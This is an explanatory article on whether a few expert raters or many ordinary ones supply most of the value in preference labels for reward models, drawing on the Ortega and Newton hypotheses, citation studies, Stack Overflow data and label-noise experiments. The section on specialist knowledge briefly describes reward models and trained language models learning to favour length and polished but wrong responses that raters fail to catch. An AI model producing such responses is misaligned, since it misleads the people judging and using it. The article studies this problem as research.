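# Do a Few Expert Raters Supply Most of the Value in Human Preference Labels? The Ortega and Newton Hypotheses Applied to Reward Models

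## Preference labels, reward models and what the Ortega hypothesis says

A reward model scores the responses of an AI language model. Developers train it on preference labels, each of which records which of two responses to the same prompt one person judged better. They then use the scores to train the language model further or to choose among its responses. The people who give the labels are raters, whom many papers call annotators or labelers. Some are crowdworkers, whom companies recruit through open online platforms without requiring any subject knowledge. Others are expert raters, whom companies choose because they know the subject, usually as shown by a degree, a profession or a test.

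Expert raters usually cost more, so a developer with a fixed budget has to choose between fewer labels from experts and more labels from ordinary raters. The right choice depends on which raters supply most of the useful information. Since the 1970s, sociologists of science have argued over a similar question, whether discovery depends on a few outstanding researchers (the Newton hypothesis) or on the many average ones (the Ortega hypothesis). Both hypotheses can be applied to raters, though imperfectly.

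### From a label to a reward model

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) divides the basic RLHF procedure into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect preference labels and train a reward model on them. Finally, they optimise the language model against the reward model's scores.

A label starts with a prompt, such as a request to explain compound interest. A language model writes two responses, A and B, and a rater reads both and records a choice. Raters often have more than two options. Lambert describes a five-point scale that runs from a strong preference for A, through a tie, to a strong preference for B, and an eight-point scale from Anthropic's early work that has no midpoint, so it allows no ties. Most of this extra detail is lost because developers commonly reduce the answer to a plain choice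 before they train on it. Both responses may be wrong, and the label records only that one was clearer, safer or less mistaken than the other.

To get from choices to scores, most developers use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons. Each response gets a score r, and the probability that a rater prefers A to B depends on the difference between the scores:

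P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Here that number is the difference between the two scores, so equal scores give 0.5, and adding ten to both leaves the probability unchanged.

Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 2.0 and B a score of 0.5. The gap is 1.5, and σ(1.5) is about 0.82, so the model predicts that a rater will pick A 82 times in 100. Training makes the recorded choices as probable as possible by minimising the average of −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all the labels. This loss is 0.20 for a label that favours A and 1.70 for one that favours B. The gradient with respect to the score gap has a size of 0.18 if the rater picked A and 0.82 if the rater picked B. A label that contradicts the model's prediction therefore pushes on the gap about four and a half times as hard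 here as one that confirms it, whether the rater caught a real error in A or misread the question.

The formula has no term for the rater, so an expert's label and a careless one count equally unless the developer adds weights. If four people judge one pair and three of them pick A, the gap that best fits their labels is ln 3, or about 1.1, regardless of who the fourth person was. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) point out in *ResponseRank* that large-scale RLHF typically includes each comparison only once, so there are no other raters to outvote a mistaken one on the same pair. The reward model has to learn from similar pairs that other people judged. Random mistakes tend to cancel out across those pairs, but mistakes that raters share do not. Lambert lists several biases that human raters are prone to, including a preference for long answers and for flattering ones.

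Human preference labels now supply only part of the training signal. According to Lambert, developers also use AI feedback, automatically checked rewards in domains where software can verify the answer, and rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a particular prompt that a language model grades against. He estimates that AI feedback costs less than a cent per judgement, against a dollar or more for human feedback. Developers still have reasons to use human labels. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but not very biased, while AI feedback is biased but not very noisy. Some research also favours sending the hard comparisons to people and the rest to a model.

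### Two hypotheses and a misleading name

The Ortega hypothesis is that progress depends substantially on the work of many average contributors. The opposing Newton hypothesis is that a small elite does most of the work that matters. For reward models, an Ortega result would be that much of the useful information comes from the many ordinary raters, and a Newton result would be that most of it comes from a skilled few.

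The Ortega hypothesis holds that large numbers of average scientists contribute substantially to scientific progress. People sometimes cite it for the idea that a few experts dominate, which is the Newton prediction. The mix-up may go back to the article that first tested the hypothesis, Jonathan and Stephen Cole's *The Ortega Hypothesis*, published in *Science* in 1972. Its subtitle says that only a few scientists contribute to scientific progress, and someone who reads only the title page could easily mistake this finding against the hypothesis for a definition of it. In the abstract, the Coles attribute the hypothesis to Ortega, the pathologist Howard Florey and others, and then question it.

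The Newton hypothesis is named for Newton's remark that he had seen further by standing on the shoulders of giants. The Ortega hypothesis is named for the Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset, who wrote in *The Revolt of the Masses* (1930) that experimental science owed a good part of its progress to "hombres fabulosamente mediocres", fabulously mediocre men, and to some who were less than mediocre. Bornmann, de Moya Anegón and Leydesdorff (2010), in *Do Scientific Advancements Lean on the Shoulders of Giants?*, compare Ortega's view of science to an iceberg, in which top-level research rests on a mass of middling work and cannot succeed without it.

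Ortega would probably have rejected the Ortega hypothesis. Endre Száva-Kováts argued in *The false 'Ortega Hypothesis'* (2004) that it misrepresents him. Ortega was an elitist who thought that science is mostly the work of geniuses, who mostly build on each other. In his view, Einstein drew on Kant and Mach, not on many small results by lesser people. Ortega did concede that some fields need systematic laboratory work that almost anyone could do within a framework set up by geniuses, but the hypothesis includes only this concession and leaves out the rest of his view.

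This dispute is about a name and doesn't affect whether average contributors matter. Still, Ortega's actual view, that a few people set the framework and many work within it, is a fair description of how companies organise labelling. Lambert describes buyers and vendors agreeing on detailed written instructions, including priorities and corner cases, for raters to apply. When ordinary raters produce good results, some of the credit may therefore belong to whoever wrote the instructions.

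In their general form, the two hypotheses are too vague to test, so researchers have made them more precise in different ways. Bornmann and colleagues did so with citations. In their version, the Ortega hypothesis implies that highly cited and moderately cited papers refer equally often to moderately cited work, while the Newton hypothesis implies that highly cited papers refer to earlier highly cited work more often than moderately cited papers do. They also mention a rival to both, Turner and Chubin's Ecclesiastes hypothesis, under which scientific advance is a matter of chance and no such pattern should appear. The same idea applies to raters, since someone who looks outstanding over fifty labels may simply have been lucky.

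Raters do not cite one another, so the citation test has no equivalent in labelling. *Investigating Ortega Hypothesis in Q&A portals* (Chhabra and Iyengar, 2019) provides a test that does transfer. It applies the hypotheses to Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. The paper treats the Newton hypothesis as the claim that the top contributors are sufficient, so a system could safely discard everybody else. Under the Ortega hypothesis, the ordinary contributors are indispensable. The test is therefore what would happen if the ordinary contributors left.

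Put like that, the Ortega hypothesis can be true even if the elite is also indispensable. The looser definitions overlap too. If a tenth of the raters supplied 60 percent of the value in a dataset, a small elite would have supplied most of the value, but the other raters' 40 percent would still be substantial. A useful answer therefore has to estimate each group's share.

Bornmann and colleagues observe that equal funding for all institutions is easier to defend if the Ortega hypothesis is true. The Newton hypothesis, if true, would make it easier to defend concentrating money on top scientists. A company buying preference labels faces much the same decision on a smaller scale.

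### What it means for a few raters to dominate

A claim that a few raters dominate can be a claim about quantity, quality or consequences, and people slide between these easily.

The claim that a few raters supply most of the value can be about quantity, quality or consequences. The quantity claim, called volume concentration, is that a small share of the raters gives a large share of the labels, whatever the labels are worth. The quality claim is that a few raters are more reliable, meaning their labels are more likely to match the judgement the developer wants to capture. The consequences claim is that removing those few raters' labels and retraining would damage the reward model more than removing all the other raters' labels. The Ortega and Newton hypotheses disagree about the consequences of removal, which depend on both quantity and quality and can't be determined from either alone.

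Suppose ten of a hundred raters give 8,000 of the 10,000 labels and are exactly as reliable as the other ninety. Removing the ten would hurt a great deal, but any other ten people of average ability could have done the same work, so this would be poor evidence for an elite. Suppose instead that each rater gives 100 labels, and that ten raters are right 95 percent of the time and the other ninety 75 percent of the time. The ten are plainly better, but they account for only 1,000 labels, and the developer would very likely lose more by dropping the 9,000 less reliable ones.

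The first of those cases shows that a removal test needs a rule for what, if anything, replaces the removed labels. If a developer deletes a group's labels and leaves the dataset smaller, the test measures quantity and quality together. Replacing them with an equal number from other raters comes closer to measuring quality alone. The developer could also replace them with whatever labels the same money would buy, which is probably the test a company cares about.

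Value per label is how much one label from a given rater improves the reward model, compared with an error-free label. Multiplying it by the number of labels a rater supplies gives only a rough estimate of that rater's contribution, because labels overlap. As the formula above implies, a correct label has almost no effect on a pair that the model already predicts with 99 percent confidence, but it may have a large effect on a subject that nobody else has covered. Two equally reliable raters can therefore contribute quite different amounts if they worked on different prompts.

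Reliability is also hard to observe because it presupposes a right answer. For a question about drug doses, that is presumably the medically correct answer, but for a birthday poem it is much less clear why an expert's choice should define it. Researchers often report agreement instead, which is the share of comparisons on which two raters choose the same response. Agreement can be much higher than reliability. For example, two raters who always pick the longer response will agree every time and may often be wrong.

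### MultiPref

Comparing experts with ordinary raters directly requires a dataset in which both groups judged the same pairs of responses and which records who gave each label. Such datasets are scarce. Jha (2026) considered four public datasets for *Whose Gold?* but had to exclude two. PRISM assigns one participant to each conversation, so no two people rate the same item. HelpSteer2 contains aggregated scores for single responses, without rater identities. Outsiders cannot rely on commercial data either. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no developer of an open model has released fully open human preference data together with the methods used to collect it.

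MultiPref, which Miranda and colleagues introduced in 2024, does meet the requirements. According to Jha, it contains 10,461 comparisons between responses from six language models, each labelled on a five-point scale by two crowdworkers and two screened experts. That makes 41,844 labels, half from each group. Kaufmann and colleagues count 227 raters and 5,323 different prompts, which works out at about 184 labels per rater and about two comparisons per prompt. They call the 10,461 items responses, but Jha's description of them as comparisons fits the rest of the design better. The raters also marked each preference as clear or slight, judged helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness separately, and gave reasons for their choices.

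Jha describes MultiPref's experts as domain experts who had passed a screening, while the dataset's creators distinguish between "normal and expert crowdworker annotations". The comparison is thus between crowdworkers who passed a screen for expertise and crowdworkers who did not have to. The gap in expertise may well be narrower than that between, say, practising doctors and the general public, so a small difference between the groups in MultiPref would not rule out a large one elsewhere.

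Because the labels are split evenly between experts and ordinary raters, an analyst can compare the quality of the two groups' labels, or leave one group out when training a reward model, and quantity will not distort the result. Individual raters within a group may still have done very different amounts of work. The design also fixes each group's share in advance, so it doesn't show how much experts and ordinary raters would contribute if they could choose for themselves.

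Two raters per group are also weak evidence of the group's opinion. When they disagree, the analyst has to leave the comparison out or adopt a rule for breaking ties. MultiPref assumes that raters within a group do not vary, which Jha tested and rejected.

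## What studies of science and Stack Overflow found

Sociologists have tested the Ortega and Newton hypotheses indirectly, mostly by looking at whose work scientists cite, because nobody can remove the average scientists from a field and see whether the discoveries stop. Researchers can count contributions more directly on Stack Overflow, because the site records who asked and answered each question and how many votes each post received.

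### Whose work physicists cite

For *The Ortega Hypothesis*, Jonathan and Stephen Cole took the most cited paper of each of 84 university physicists and looked up the researchers whose work it cited. A review on the blog Nintil gives the main figures. Researchers at nine top departments, who made up 21 percent of physicists, received 60 percent of the citations. Researchers with at least one award made up 26 percent and received 70 percent. Highly cited researchers, with more than 60 citations of their own, received 43 percent against a baseline of 8 percent. The Coles also found that even the less cited papers in *Physical Review*, a leading physics journal, drew disproportionately on the work of eminent scientists.

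On average, physicists at the top nine departments each received between five and six times as many of these citations as physicists elsewhere. But 40 percent of the citations still went to people outside those departments, and 57 percent went to people who were not highly cited. Some of these people were eminent in other ways, and the Coles estimated that non-elite scientists produced only 15 to 20 percent of the work cited in important papers. That share is arguably still a substantial contribution, which is all that the Ortega hypothesis requires.

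The Coles answered that these scientists are replaceable. Their example was Murray Gell-Mann, then one of the leading particle physicists, who would be hard to replace, while a scientist he cited once would be much easier to replace. They thought laboratory technicians were replaceable too, because many people could do their work, necessary as it is. In the Coles' view, somebody has to do the ordinary work, but it doesn't matter much who. They tentatively suggested that physics could have fewer physicists without making slower progress. According to Nintil, they had in mind a cut of about half of new PhDs.

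Stephen Cole later found evidence against that suggestion. In *Little science, big science revisited* (1985), Cole and Meyer studied new assistant professors in American physics departments between 1963 and 1975. Hiring rose sharply in the early 1960s and then fell sharply. If the extra recruits had been weaker, the proportion who produced cited work should have dropped in the boom years. It stayed roughly constant, so Cole and Meyer concluded that the number of scientists able to contribute grows in proportion to the number who enter the field.

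Their standard was low, since one citation within three years of appointment was enough. Even so, according to Nintil, 45 percent of the physicists hired between 1963 and 1965 received no citations over 11 years. In principle physics could have done without them, but the departments that hired them apparently could not identify them in advance.

### Do citations record who contributed?

All of this assumes that scientists cite the work they use. MacRoberts and MacRoberts (1987), in *Testing the Ortega hypothesis*, rejected that assumption. They said the data were faulty and the results were artifacts, and recommended suspending any policy based on this research.

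They argue, as Nintil explains it, that bibliographies are incomplete in a way that favours the elite. Suppose a paper could not have been written without ten earlier ones, but later authors take those ten for granted and cite only the paper that combined them. That paper becomes famous while the ten stop being cited, so citations would look more concentrated than the contributions were.

Nintil replies that counting the missing citations would probably make the distribution even more unequal. Biologists, for example, mention PCR, a standard method for copying DNA, all the time without citing the already famous paper on it. Meng, Varol and Barabási (2023), in *Hidden Citations Obscure True Impact in Science*, provide some support for this. They used machine learning on the full text of papers to find hidden citations, where authors name a discovery without citing the work that introduced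 it, and identified 343 topics in physics where this happens. The papers behind those topics were already heavily cited, with 434 ordinary citations on average, compared with 1.4 for all the physics papers in the collection. They also had on average 0.98 hidden citations for every ordinary one, although Meng and colleagues regard their figures for individual papers as provisional.

However, the method can only find discoveries that have their own catchphrase, such as "quantum discord". It misses small measurements that nobody named, which are the kind of work the MacRoberts critique is about. Famous papers clearly lose a lot of credit in citation counts, but it is unknown how much obscure papers lose.

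Scientists also cite work that did not influence them. *Creativity in Science and the Link to Cited References* (2018) reports interviews with the scientists who wrote eight breakthrough papers in scientometrics, the quantitative study of science. When asked where their ideas had come from, they rarely pointed to anything in their own reference lists.

Some authors probably have not read what they cite. Hoerman and Nowicke (1995), in *Secondary and Tertiary Citing*, looked for copied references in the literature on the Ortega hypothesis itself. Seven articles quoted the same passage from Ortega, and six of them contained the same three transcription errors, which go back to Jonathan Cole's dissertation. Another author miscited *The Revolt of the Masses* as *The Revolution of the Masses*, and two more repeated the mistake. Such copying adds citations to works that people already cite, so at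 least some of the concentration of citations reflects visibility.

### The test on papers from 2003

Bornmann and colleagues ran a much larger version of the Coles' test. They used papers published in 2003 in 6,578 journals, with samples ranging from 41,095 papers in the social sciences to 366,974 in the physical sciences, and the earlier papers they cited. They sorted both the citing and the cited papers into six classes by how many citations each received in the five years after publication: the top 1 percent, the next 4 percent, the next 5, the next 15, the next 25 and the bottom half.

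The Newton hypothesis predicts that top papers cite other top papers more often than middling papers (here the 50th to the 90th percentile) do. The Ortega hypothesis predicts that top and middling papers cite middling work equally often. The Ecclesiastes hypothesis, which is that chance decides, predicts no pattern.

The Newton prediction held in all four broad fields. The top 1 percent of papers cited other top papers more than any other class of papers did, and middling papers cited more middling work. The differences were large in the life and health sciences, smaller in the physical sciences and smallest in the social sciences. Across all citing papers, the top 1 percent of earlier work received more than 20 percent of references in the life and health sciences, less than 20 percent in the physical sciences and less than 10 percent in the social sciences.

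Bornmann and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap between fields. The social sciences contain many schools of thought with few connections between them, so they may have less of a shared elite to cite. The gap may also come from the database, which covered 43 percent of the references in life-science papers and only 3 percent of those in social-science papers. Much of the important work in the social sciences may appear in books. With so little coverage, the social-science result is weak evidence for either hypothesis.

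They also worried about "lazy authors citing the most obvious papers", so they repeated the analysis using only references to papers from 2002. The pattern hardly changed. Someone writing in 2002 or 2003 could not have known how many citations those papers would eventually collect, so the citing authors were probably not just following citation counts. They could still have been influenced by well-known names, because a new paper from a famous laboratory is visible on the day it appears.

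That possibility matters for the Ecclesiastes hypothesis. The result rules out pure chance, but in Turner and Chubin's account luck can make one of several similar scientists prominent, and prominence then attracts more citations, which sociologists call the Matthew effect. The direct evidence that Nintil reviews suggests this effect is fairly small, at least for awards. Azoulay and colleagues followed scientists who won a prestigious appointment from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, an American research funder. Papers that were two or more years old at the time gained nothing from the appointment. Papers from the year before it gained about three citations each, and the gain shrank to about one over the following decade. The Coles had a similar result for Nobel laureates in physics. Recent winners averaged 42 citations in the 1961 index, while physicists who would win over the next few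 years averaged 62.

So the elite that citation studies identify is probably not just an effect of fame, but that doesn't show that science could manage with only that elite. Bornmann and colleagues note that a fair share of the work top papers cite is itself middling, and that nobody knows whether researchers could have made the important contributions without it. They also point out that Ortega was writing about experimental science, which depends on technical support and other help that reference lists don't record. Their test establishes that top papers cite top papers more than other papers do. We would need a removal test to learn what happens when the rest are missing.

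### Who asks and who answers on Stack Overflow

Chhabra and Iyengar came closer to a removal test, because on Stack Overflow they could see what each group of users supplied. They downloaded the site's data in August 2016 and left out the 56 percent of registered users who had never posted. They ranked the rest by how many questions and answers they had posted in total, and divided them into six classes at the percentile boundaries Bornmann and colleagues had used. The least active half had posted once or twice each. The top 1 percent had each posted at least 151 times, and one of them had written 33,135 answers.

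For most comparisons, they merged the lower four classes. The resulting shares were:

| Contributors, by number of posts | Questions | Answers | Votes on questions | Votes on answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least active 95% | 56.4% | 24.1% | 34.8% | 17.4% |
| Next 4% | 26.1% | 25.1% | 31.9% | 21.8% |
| Most active 1% | 17.5% | 50.5% | 33.3% | 60.8% |

Chhabra and Iyengar read this as support for the Ortega hypothesis. The most active users supply most of the good answers, but they ask few questions and so depend on other users for questions to answer. The least active 95 percent of users asked 47.5 percent of the questions that the top 1 percent answered. Chhabra and Iyengar therefore argue that a site with only elite users would fail, though they accept that the elite is also essential and that both hypotheses may be partly true.

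The Stack Overflow result is a good argument against the strong Newton claim, that the elite is sufficient. The site would lose about 83 percent of its questions if only the top 1 percent of users had ever posted, and half of its answers if that 1 percent had never posted. But asking and answering are different jobs. The result shows that answerers need askers, which would be true even if every answer from the less active users were useless.

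The finding about whose questions the elite answered is also less striking when compared with who asked questions overall. The least active 95 percent asked 56.4 percent of all questions and 47.5 percent of those the top answerers answered, which is somewhat less than if the top answerers had picked questions at random. The top answerers answered each other's questions more than chance would predict, since the top 1 percent asked 17.5 percent of all questions but 25.2 percent of those that the top 1 percent answered. The comparison is rough because a question with several answers can count more than once.

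Chhabra and Iyengar also claim that elite users are worse at asking questions. They base this on a network analysis in which users score well as askers if good answerers respond to them, and well as answerers if they respond to good askers. The least active 95 percent had a total asking score of 0.483, compared with 0.227 for the top 1 percent. But these are group totals, and the first group has 95 times as many members as the second. The top 1 percent asked 17.5 percent of the questions and received 33.3 percent of the question votes, about three times as many votes per question as the least active 95 percent. There is therefore little sign that elite users asked bad questions, although as a group they asked fewer.

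A Stack Overflow question corresponds most closely to a prompt in preference labelling, and supplying prompts is a different contribution from judging responses. We can therefore learn about raters from Stack Overflow only by comparing answerers with each other.

### Volume and quality

The top 1 percent on Stack Overflow wrote 50.5 percent of the answers and received three-fifths of the answer votes. They would have received 50.5 percent of the votes if every answer had received the same number, so only the remaining ten percentage points come from writing answers that people liked better.

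The averages per answer support much the same conclusion. Answers from the top 1 percent received 2.92 votes on average, 27 percent more than the 2.30 for answers from the least active half. The gap is wider against the whole of the least active 95 percent, at about 67 percent more votes per answer, based on the shares in the table. Even this larger estimate of the difference in quality is modest compared with the difference in volume, since a typical member of the top group wrote about 200 times as many answers.

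The ranking explains part of this. Chhabra and Iyengar defined the elite by activity, so somebody who wrote two brilliant answers and left counts among the masses. They suspect that the least active half does so well because a few experts drop in to answer one or two questions. If so, the average of 2.30 depends heavily on people who answered only when they had something to contribute, and it may be a poor guide to how well an average person would answer a question somebody else chose. The 200-fold difference may not carry over to paid raters either, since the company that hires them strongly influences how much each one does.

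Votes also varied widely within each group, with standard deviations of about 15 for the least active half and 20 for the top 1 percent, several times the averages. A small number of very popular answers must account for much of the total in both groups.

Science also has a very active minority. According to *Are Scientists Changing their Research Productivity Classes* (2024), earlier research in Poland found that the most productive 10 percent of scientists produced about half of all publications. In science, however, the active minority may also produce much better work. Nintil cites a 2014 study by Ioannidis and colleagues, which found that only 1 percent of the 15 million scientists who published between 1996 and 2011 did so every year. That group accounted for 40 percent of all papers and 87 percent of the papers with more than 1,000 citations, so their papers were about ten times as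 likely as other papers to be cited that often.

That ten-fold ratio isn't directly comparable to the 27 percent on Stack Overflow. It concerns a tiny number of exceptional papers, and differences between groups are usually larger at the extremes than on average. Papers also have several authors, so a prolific professor's name may be on work that depended heavily on people who published only once. Still, the most active contributors can be far better than others in one setting and only slightly better in another.

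Even within one setting, who appears to contribute most can depend on how researchers measure contributions. Wikipedia has no division between asking and answering, since all editors can do the same job. In *Who Writes Wikipedia* (2020), Chhabra and Iyengar examined the full history of 100 of the site's most edited articles, nearly two million revisions. By several measures, less active editors had added more new content than the most active ones, who did more of the restructuring and formatting. In the article on George W. Bush, the person who had contributed the most surviving words, excluding very common ones, had edited it only once.

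That supports Ortega more directly than the Stack Overflow result does. But an earlier study by Priedhorsky and colleagues, which they discuss, counted how often readers viewed the words each editor had added, and found that a small proportion of editors supplied the vast majority of the value. The choice of articles may also favour the Ortega hypothesis, since the most edited articles presumably attract the most passing contributors.

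### Is the skill real?

Individual users can differ greatly even if active and inactive users differ only modestly on average. Posnett, Warburg and colleagues (2012), in *Mining Stack Exchange*, looked for such individual differences on Server Fault, a smaller site in the same network as Stack Overflow, because Stack Overflow was too large for their methods. They measured an answer's quality by its score, which is the votes in favour minus the votes against. They distinguished score from a user's reputation, which mostly reflects how many questions the user has answered.

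They took everyone with more than ten answers and split them into the top 5 percent, the middle 90 percent and the bottom 5 percent by the average score of their first five answers. They then sampled five later answers from each person. The top group still scored higher than the others, although its scores had fallen somewhat towards the average. The bottom group had improved a little but still scored lower. Practice seemed to make no difference, since people's scores were almost identical in the first and second halves of their time on the site.

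Posnett and colleagues also calculated a "stickiness coefficient", which is 1 if people who start above or below the average always stay on the same side of it and 0 if their starting position has no lasting effect. They got 0.49 (95 percent confidence interval 0.47 to 0.51), which they call high. It is perhaps closer to moderate, but it is far too large for luck alone to explain. Some people consistently write answers that others value more. A site can begin to identify them after about five answers, but how much they write is a poor way to find them.

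Part of that consistency may come from choice of subject and speed rather than skill. A person who always answers questions on a popular subject will collect more votes than an equally good person who works on an obscure one. *Knowledge fixation and accretion* (2014), which analyzed the full Stack Overflow data, found that an answer's timing was as strong a predictor of whether the asker would accept it as features of the answer that people sometimes associate with quality. Very active users may gain from this if they spend more time watching for new questions, in which case their 27 percent advantage overstates how much better their answers are. It could also understate the difference if they take on difficult questions that few people read.

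## The case that a few skilled raters supply most of the value

*Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025), a paper on what reward models have in common with automatic metrics for judging text, takes the Newton view of raters. It says that reward models often judge better than non-experts and that only the very best labels still improve them. If so, a developer who buys another ten thousand ordinary labels is mostly paying for mistakes the reward model would not have made.

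People who hold this view can make three arguments for it. Wrong labels do harm, so a careless rater may be worse than none. A growing share of comparisons requires knowledge that ordinary raters lack. And the companies with the most labelling experience pay for specialists.

### How much harm wrong labels do

A wrong label is worse than a missing one because it trains the reward model in the wrong direction. Suppose response A is better than response B. If 10 percent of raters pick B, the score gap that best fits their labels under the Bradley-Terry formula is ln 9, or about 2.2. If 40 percent pick B, the gap is ln 1.5, or about 0.4. A still gets the higher score, but other errors in the model could easily reverse such a small lead.

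Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, tested how label errors affect a language model trained on them. They trained a large reward model on real labels and treated its scores as correct, so they could generate new labels with any error rate they chose. They then trained a smaller language model on those labels using direct preference optimisation, a method that needs no separate reward model. They measured the win rate, which is how often the trained model's responses beat those of the same model before this training.

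When fewer than 30 percent of the labels were wrong, raising the error rate by ten percentage points lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40 percent, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped when 45 percent of the labels were wrong, and did harm only when the labels were completely random.

This is a good reason to pay for accuracy, but it also means quite unreliable raters are still useful. Gao and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that 19 to 37 percent of crowdworkers' preferences are wrong, and across most of that range, extra errors do relatively little harm.

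Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, looked for harmful labels in HH-RLHF, a dataset of about 161,000 comparisons that crowdworkers made for Anthropic. They trained ten reward models on it, each with the data in a different order. For each comparison, they subtracted the rejected response's score from the chosen response's score and averaged the result across the ten models. The average was negative for about a quarter of the comparisons, which means the models on average scored the rejected response higher, even though they had trained on that label. The researchers then sorted the comparisons by this average, divided them into ten equal groups and trained a new reward model on each group alone.

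The two lowest slices produced reward models that did worse than random guessing, and the next two produced models that did about as well as guessing. The other six all produced useful models, though the top slice did not produce the best one. Reversing the labels in the two lowest slices made those comparisons useful too, so many of the original labels there were probably backwards. GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, agreed with 16.4 percent of the original labels on the 500 lowest-ranked comparisons in the validation data and 95.6 percent on the 500 highest-ranked.

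By this measure, 40 percent of a widely used dataset was useless or harmful on its own. This overstates the harm in ordinary training, because sorting groups together wrong labels that would otherwise be mixed with correct ones and outweighed by them.

Dropping the weakest comparisons can improve the final model. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, kept only the HH-RLHF comparisons with the largest score gaps. A Llama 2 model did best with 60 percent of the data. GPT-4 chose its responses over the dataset's preferred responses 89.8 percent of the time, up from 80.1 percent with all the data. Two other models gained about 5 points with 40 percent of the data and about 11 points with 50 percent. These are the best of several cuts for each model, so they probably overstate the method's benefit somewhat. For Llama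 2, a random 40 percent of the comparisons did as well as the full set, which suggests that many of the labels were redundant.

A developer may not notice wrong labels. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, found that randomly swapping 10 percent of HH-RLHF's labels lowered a reward model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. The gap between the scores of better and worse responses shrank much faster. It halved once about 16 percent of the labels were swapped for a small model and 33 percent for a larger one. The Bradley-Terry formula predicts this pattern, because the swaps shrink the better response's lead without reversing it. With half the labels swapped, choosing the highest-scoring of up to 64 responses worked no better than choosing one at random, yet the chosen responses' scores kept rising as the number of responses grew.

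Wu also swapped 30 percent of the labels, targeting either the closest comparisons or the clearest ones. Swapping the closest nearly destroyed the signal, while swapping the clearest left it largely intact. If that holds generally, accuracy matters most where judging is hardest, which is presumably where experts have the biggest advantage. But this is hard to reconcile with the earlier work. Gao and colleagues found that errors concentrated on close pairs did about as much harm as random ones, and in *Secrets of RLHF* a reward model learned almost nothing from close comparisons. The difference may come from how each study identified close comparisons.

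### Knowledge that ordinary raters lack

Early language models often gave responses that were garbled or beside the point, and most people could see which of two was better. Now both may be fluent and well organised, and the only important difference may be a drug dose or how a program handles an empty file. A rater who cannot spot the difference still has to choose, and may go by length, confidence or formatting. The reward model then learns to give those features high scores. A language model optimised against it will learn to write responses that look right even when they are wrong, which makes the next round of comparisons harder to judge. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* cites some evidence of this from Wen and colleagues, who found that reinforcement learning may produce errors that people find increasingly difficult to detect.

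An experiment by Wu suggests how easily this could start. Fifty people on Prolific, a website for recruiting research participants, compared pairs of AI responses and explained their choices. Four times per person, the page asking for an explanation showed the response they had rejected as if they had chosen it. They noticed only 9 percent of these swaps. One participant had picked a sensible explanation of why people call Lucifer the morning star. When the page showed the other response, which says that Lucifer is a planet, the participant praised it for being "specific and accurate". But experts might miss swaps too. Wu did not test any, and in the original version of this experiment, people missed 87 percent of swaps between photographs of faces, which take no special knowledge to compare.

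The evidence from training is more indirect. In the label-swapping experiment, the correlation between a response's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 with half of them swapped. So a reward model that cannot learn about quality from its labels seems to rely on length instead. But a rater who doesn't know the subject would probably make more systematic, and therefore more harmful, mistakes than random swaps do. A proper test, which none of these noise experiments included, would have experts and ordinary raters label the same technical comparisons, train a reward model on each set of labels, and check which model scores polished mistakes higher than plain correct answers.

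### Specialists in practice

Some developers already recruit raters by subject. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of 40,476 comparisons that NVIDIA built with four pools of raters. Raters in the STEM pool needed a relevant degree, those who judged code needed work experience in software engineering, and those in the multilingual pool needed to be fluent in the language. The general pool, which judged 46 percent of the comparisons, had less strict requirements. More than 6,400 people took part, so NVIDIA was screening a large workforce rather than relying on a few outstanding raters.

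Three to five people judged each comparison on a six-point scale without a midpoint. The researchers dropped any comparison that a rater had marked as having no valid response. For the rest, they kept the three labels that agreed most, dropped the comparison if even those were more than two points apart, and averaged the three. The remaining labels had a weighted kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement, but high agreement was expected because the researchers had removed the labels that disagreed most. The rule is odd for a project that values expertise, because if one rater in five spots an error that the other four miss, the filter discards that rater's label.

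The best reward models scored 82.4 percent on RM-Bench and 73.7 percent on JudgeBench, two tests of whether a reward model can tell correct responses from incorrect ones. The previous best leaderboard scores were 70.1 and 64.3. Training on NVIDIA's previous dataset, HelpSteer2-Preference, gave 70.7 on RM-Bench with the old starting model and 77.3 with a newer one, so much of the gain on that test came from the newer starting model.

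The researchers also trained reward models on different combinations of the pools, which amounts to a rough removal test:

| Pools used for training | Comparisons | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 40,476 | 78.5 | 68.9 |
| All except STEM | 35,558 | 77.1 | 70.3 |
| All except general | 21,838 | 77.2 | 70.3 |
| All except code | 31,619 | 76.6 | 70.9 |
| All except multilingual | 32,413 | 79.9 | 73.7 |
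| STEM only | 4,918 | 78.4 | 68.9 |
| General only | 18,638 | 77.1 | 69.7 |
| Code only | 8,857 | 73.5 | 72.0 |
| Multilingual only | 8,063 | 82.4 | 69.4 |

The STEM pool looks valuable for its size. Alone, it did about as well as the general pool with roughly a quarter as many comparisons, and removing it lowered the RM-Bench score about as much as removing the general pool. But both drops were under two points, and removing either pool raised the JudgeBench score. Perhaps 5,000 comparisons from any competent pool would have done as well. The pools also judged different prompts, so the STEM result may reflect the prompts as much as the raters. A fair comparison would need general raters to label the same set of STEM prompts.

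The results from the code pool fit the Newton view less well. The reward model trained only on software engineers' labels got 54.8 percent on JudgeBench's coding questions, the lowest score of any combination in the table and not much better than guessing. The one trained only on STEM labels got 66.7 percent. On RM-Bench's hard pairs, in which the worse response is longer or more heavily formatted, the code-only model got 52.2 percent. It got 94.0 percent when the better response was the longer or more heavily formatted one. The model had apparently learned from the engineers' labels to prefer responses that look right, which is the fault that experts should prevent. The researchers think the cause may be that they told raters to consider comments and coding style, while the coding tests count only correctness. The reward model least influenced by appearance was trained on labels from raters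 who needed only fluency in a language, and it got 80.0 percent on the hard pairs.

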